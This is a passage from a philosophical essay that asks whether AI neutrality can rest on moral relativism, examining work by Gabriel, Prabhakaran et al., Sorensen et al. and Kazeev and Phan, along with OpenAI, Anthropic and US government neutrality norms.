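4. People are free and equal, so nobody should dominate others in this way.
5. So developers should use principles that people could agree on despite their different moralities.

Step 1 comes from Rawls's account of reasonable disagreement, which allows that one moral theory may be true. Gabriel doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth, but his argument does not depend on this.

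Gabriel and the vulgar relativist both object to people imposing their values on others, but in step 4 Gabriel bases his objection on human equality, a premise the vulgar relativist lacked. He assumes equality from the start rather than deriving it from the fact that people disagree. If equality were true only relative to liberal codes, a developer whose code ranked people by birth would have no reason to look for a fair process.

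Gabriel does not limit the premise in that way. He considers aligning each AI system with the idea of justice that the surrounding society accepts, and finds this appealing up to a point. But he says only "a naive form of cultural relativism" would permit every such idea of justice, or let whoever governs a territory decide how people use AI there. He thinks developers may have to build in constraints where a practice is oppressive, even if most of the society supports that practice. So the employer who wanted a staff rule barring women from becoming site managers could not make his case merely by showing that his neighbours agree with him.

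Gabriel describes three ways of finding fair principles. One is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Another is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance and consider what people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the employer or the excluded woman would probably not choose an assistant that helps exclude her. The third is to combine people's views by voting or by some formula, although Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every such formula violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

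Each procedure favours some moralities over others. The employer may believe that God gave men authority over women. Behind the veil he would have to set that belief aside, and he could object that the procedure makes him ignore the most important fact. A defender can answer that the woman has to set her convictions aside too, but this is a good answer only if the two have equal standing, which the employer denies.

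### Human rights

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues take the first of these options and propose universal human rights as a shared standard. They worry that researchers in Western institutions build local values into systems used all over the world, and seldom state those values clearly enough for others to contest them.

The paper supports the proposal in two ways. The first is a non-relative moral claim that human life has value and that everyone has certain rights simply by being born, whatever their nationality or religion. The second is that people across the world already accept human rights. The paper cites support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, as well as movements that have claimed these rights, from indigenous rights campaigns to the Arab Spring.

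A relativist could use the second kind of support. But a right that holds only because every society's code contains it would lapse in any society that dropped it, and a government that wants AI to help its torturers has probably already dropped the right not to be tortured. An objection that this government could not escape by changing its code requires the moral claim. Agreement makes a standard easier to apply and enforce, but it does not explain why the standard binds people who reject it.

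The paper discusses the cultural relativist objection that one society may lawfully do what another regards as a violation of human rights, so nobody should impose Western ideas of rights on the Third World. The step to that conclusion is the vulgar relativist's inference again. Prabhakaran and colleagues leave the inference unchallenged and reply with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", that human rights are a minimal response to values found across cultures and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. A secret police force with files on every citizen, for example, is much the same threat wherever it operates.

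They also answer the charge that human rights are a form of neo-imperialism. They admit that Western states have sometimes used the language of rights for their own ends. But the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and anti-colonial movements later appealed to human rights against foreign rule. This history does not show that the doctrine serves only the West, nor does it show that the doctrine is true.

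Human rights support neutrality on some questions and forbid it on others. The Universal Declaration protects freedom of expression, which gives a developer some reason not to use an assistant to push people towards approved opinions. It also protects people from discrimination, so it counts against drafting the employer's rule. It gives little guidance on whether grown children should take in their ageing parents, and an assistant could fairly set out several views on that question. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that respect for human rights is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

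Gabriel described a trade-off in 2020. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but rule out only certain acts. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

### What counts as a reasonable answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can be pluralistic. Suppose people ask a model whether parents should ever smack their children.

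| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from whichever perspective it is told to adopt | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a certain population would | Which population to copy |

The first kind is closest to what most people mean by neutrality. It is named after the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, *or* if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.

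Because of the "or", popularity can make an answer reasonable without any evidence. "Women should not manage building sites" would qualify wherever enough people believe it. In a slave-owning society where hardly anyone was an abolitionist, "slavery is wrong" might not qualify, and the model would then leave out the answer its users most needed to hear. Few people would agree with it, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for such a moral claim.

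The definition also does not specify the population. If the population is the user's own society, the range of reasonable answers varies from place to place, much as moral truth does for a relativist. This is not relativism, because a view can deserve a mention without being true, even for the people who hold it. If the population is the whole world, the model could omit a view that nearly everyone in a small country holds.

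A developer could avoid these results by restricting the window further, but would then have to justify those restrictions separately. Rawls used "reasonable" in a moral sense, to describe people who are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. By that standard, the employer's view may be unreasonable however many people share it. So two developers could both promise to present every reasonable view and produce very different assistants.

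Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window could lead to false balance, and suggest that a model might also report how much support each answer has. They say that pluralism may never be completely neutral but can be a fairer way of responding. They mention similar difficulties for the other two kinds of pluralism. Somebody has to exclude perspectives such as hate speech from a steerable model, and a distributional model will often repeat a harmful opinion if it is common.

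Sorensen and colleagues give several types of reasons for wanting pluralism. Some are practical. For example, training a model on average preferences treats disagreement as an error in the data. Another reason is that many modern societies value the acceptance of competing views. By itself, this reason applies only to those societies, just as a duty of tolerance in L's code applied only to the citizens of L. But Sorensen and colleagues also argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that AI systems should reflect human diversity because it is a desirable feature of societies. They do not limit these claims to societies that already accept them.

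### Pluralism with fixed limits

Two papers from 2026 are more explicit about which values they do not leave open. *Positive Alignment*, by researchers at several universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI should help people flourish while letting them decide what a good life is. It suggests that developers can base their systems on values that recur across many cultures: bodily and psychological safety, relationships, the ability to act for oneself and to make sense of one's life, and a place in a moral community.

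The paper gives two main reasons for not going further than this. One is paternalism, since people should direct their own lives. A user may ask for a system that holds her to her long-term goals, but nobody else should choose those goals for her. The other is uncertainty. Individuals often misjudge what will make them better off, and cultures revise their values. Expressing uncertainty keeps a system from becoming an authority and leaves moral responsibility with people.

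The first reason is a moral premise about persons, and the paper acknowledges that not everyone shares it. Some traditions, it notes, rank even the anchor values below collective stability or institutional authority. The paper still recommends anchoring AI to values that at least do not rule out liberty and pluralism, and it calls the design of AI "an inescapable exercise in normative choice" where values are fundamentally opposed. The second reason resembles Mill's argument from fallibility, which relativism could weaken.

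This is consistent with the paper's remark that there is no "view from nowhere". A person can know that she values liberty because of where she grew up and still think that governments everywhere ought to respect it.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, allow pluralism in an AI system only if it meets fixed standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the aim, and the other three limit how a system may pursue it. For example, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Within these standards, it should adapt its language and manners to its users. It should also adapt its advice where societies make different but legitimate trade-offs, such as between economic growth and conservation. It should not treat bribery as acceptable because bribery is normal in the user's country.

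Kazeev and Phan want a floor because they think many values people hold do harm. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties was never justifiable. They also cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. They accept that using connections may be the sensible way to get a job in a corrupt state, so they do not blame tolerance of corruption on bad character. But an assistant that helped everyone use connections in this way would help keep the state corrupt.

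Neutrality norms for AI rest on the premise that some values make societies thrive, others make them fail, and AI should not strengthen the second kind. This premise is meant to apply to rich democracies and poor countries alike, whatever the local majority thinks, so it is non-relative. It resembles the consequentialist's principle about polygamy.

They consider the objection that the floor is itself a Western product of the Enlightenment. They concede that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but say what matters is whether a standard has a benchmark outside people's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably officials apply the rules. Attitudes to gender roles have no such benchmark, so a developer who wanted to follow them could only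 tally people's opinions.

This explains why majority belief does not make a claim accurate, but not why AI ought to be accurate in a society that prefers an edifying falsehood. Similarly, a country's birth rate can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion, but it does not follow that AI should try to raise it. Kazeev and Phan partly admit this when they call the commitment to external benchmarks a tradition-bound choice, though one that AI researchers have in practice already made. An appeal to that choice will not persuade a censor who has made a different one.

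The floor may also exclude less than they hope. They say such commitments keep an AI system from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. If the employer defends his rule by claiming that women cannot read site plans, accuracy rules out that defense. But if he says only that it is improper for a woman to give orders to men, he has made no factual claim that a benchmark could refute. His country's law may permit the exclusion, and his firm can apply the rule predictably to every woman it employs. So nothing in the floor clearly forbids the assistant to draft the rule.

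Kazeev and Phan allow additional limits on requests that are lawful but harmful. But to count the exclusion as this kind of harm, a developer needs a premise about what people owe to women, and the floor does not contain one.

### Developers and the US government

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a revision in early 2025, gave intellectual freedom as a reason for letting models discuss controversial subjects. OpenAI says a model should give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. The company argues that AI tools increasingly shape public discussion, and that progress and innovation require a free exchange of information and perspectives.

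This too is close to Mill's argument. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also says it invests in ways for the public to comment on the rules partly to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. An objectivist could share this concern about power, as she could share Altman's concern.

OpenAI's restraint about opinions does not extend to facts. The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) lists an incorrect medication dosage among the errors an assistant should avoid, and whether a dose is safe does not depend on the user's culture. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

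Anthropic gives a different kind of reason in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on both sides of deep moral and political divisions and so owes them fairness and some reticence about personal opinions. It adds that this does not excuse false balance where the evidence is clear. It also leaves open whether ethics is objective or depends partly on culture, so its case for even-handedness cannot depend on relativism being true.

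A duty that comes with a role, like a driver's duty to help a stranded motorist, depends on circumstances, so it is not relative in the metaethical sense. It is less obvious that an AI assistant has such a role. A judge must decide between two parties who are both in court, whereas the employer's assistant hears only from the employer.

The United States government has its own neutrality norm for the AI it buys. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance on applying the principles to contracts.

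The order's justification is that ideological bias makes a model's answers less accurate, and that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice truth to an agenda. This premise is closer to objectivism than to relativism. The order also shows how much a neutrality norm depends on who writes it. Its chief example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", but people who support such programmes often regard them as a matter of fairness and would say that the order takes a side.

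### When the premises are contested too

A relativist might reply that none of this is an improvement. Some people deny that human beings are equal, others rank authority above liberty, and governments that censor the news evidently do not put accuracy first. Gabriel's argument is especially vulnerable to this reply, because step 1 seems to apply to step 4. If we cannot convince everyone of the true morality by evidence and reason, we probably cannot convince everyone that people are free and equal. A developer who relies on equality would then be imposing it on those who disagree.

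Written agreement on principles does not remove the difficulty either. Jobin and colleagues (2019), whom Gabriel cites, reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. They found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles mean and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

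The objection is correct that the premises are contested, but a contested premise is a different problem from an invalid inference. If people are free and equal, developers have a reason not to dominate them, and someone who rejects that conclusion can say which premise he denies. The inference from relativism to neutrality fails even if relativism is true, so someone who defends neutrality that way has not yet given a reason that anyone could examine.

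People who state their premises can also argue about them. If the employer complains that a foreign company is imposing its values on him, he is assuming that it matters whether people have to live under rules they reject. The woman on his staff can then make the same complaint about his rule. He could answer that only men are entitled to make it, but he would have to explain why, and she could challenge his explanation.

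Some of the proposals allow this kind of challenge. Prabhakaran and colleagues want developers to state their values so that people can debate them, and Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities contest it. Neither arrangement guarantees agreement. The employer may listen to every argument and keep his view, and the developer will still have to decide whether the assistant writes his rule.
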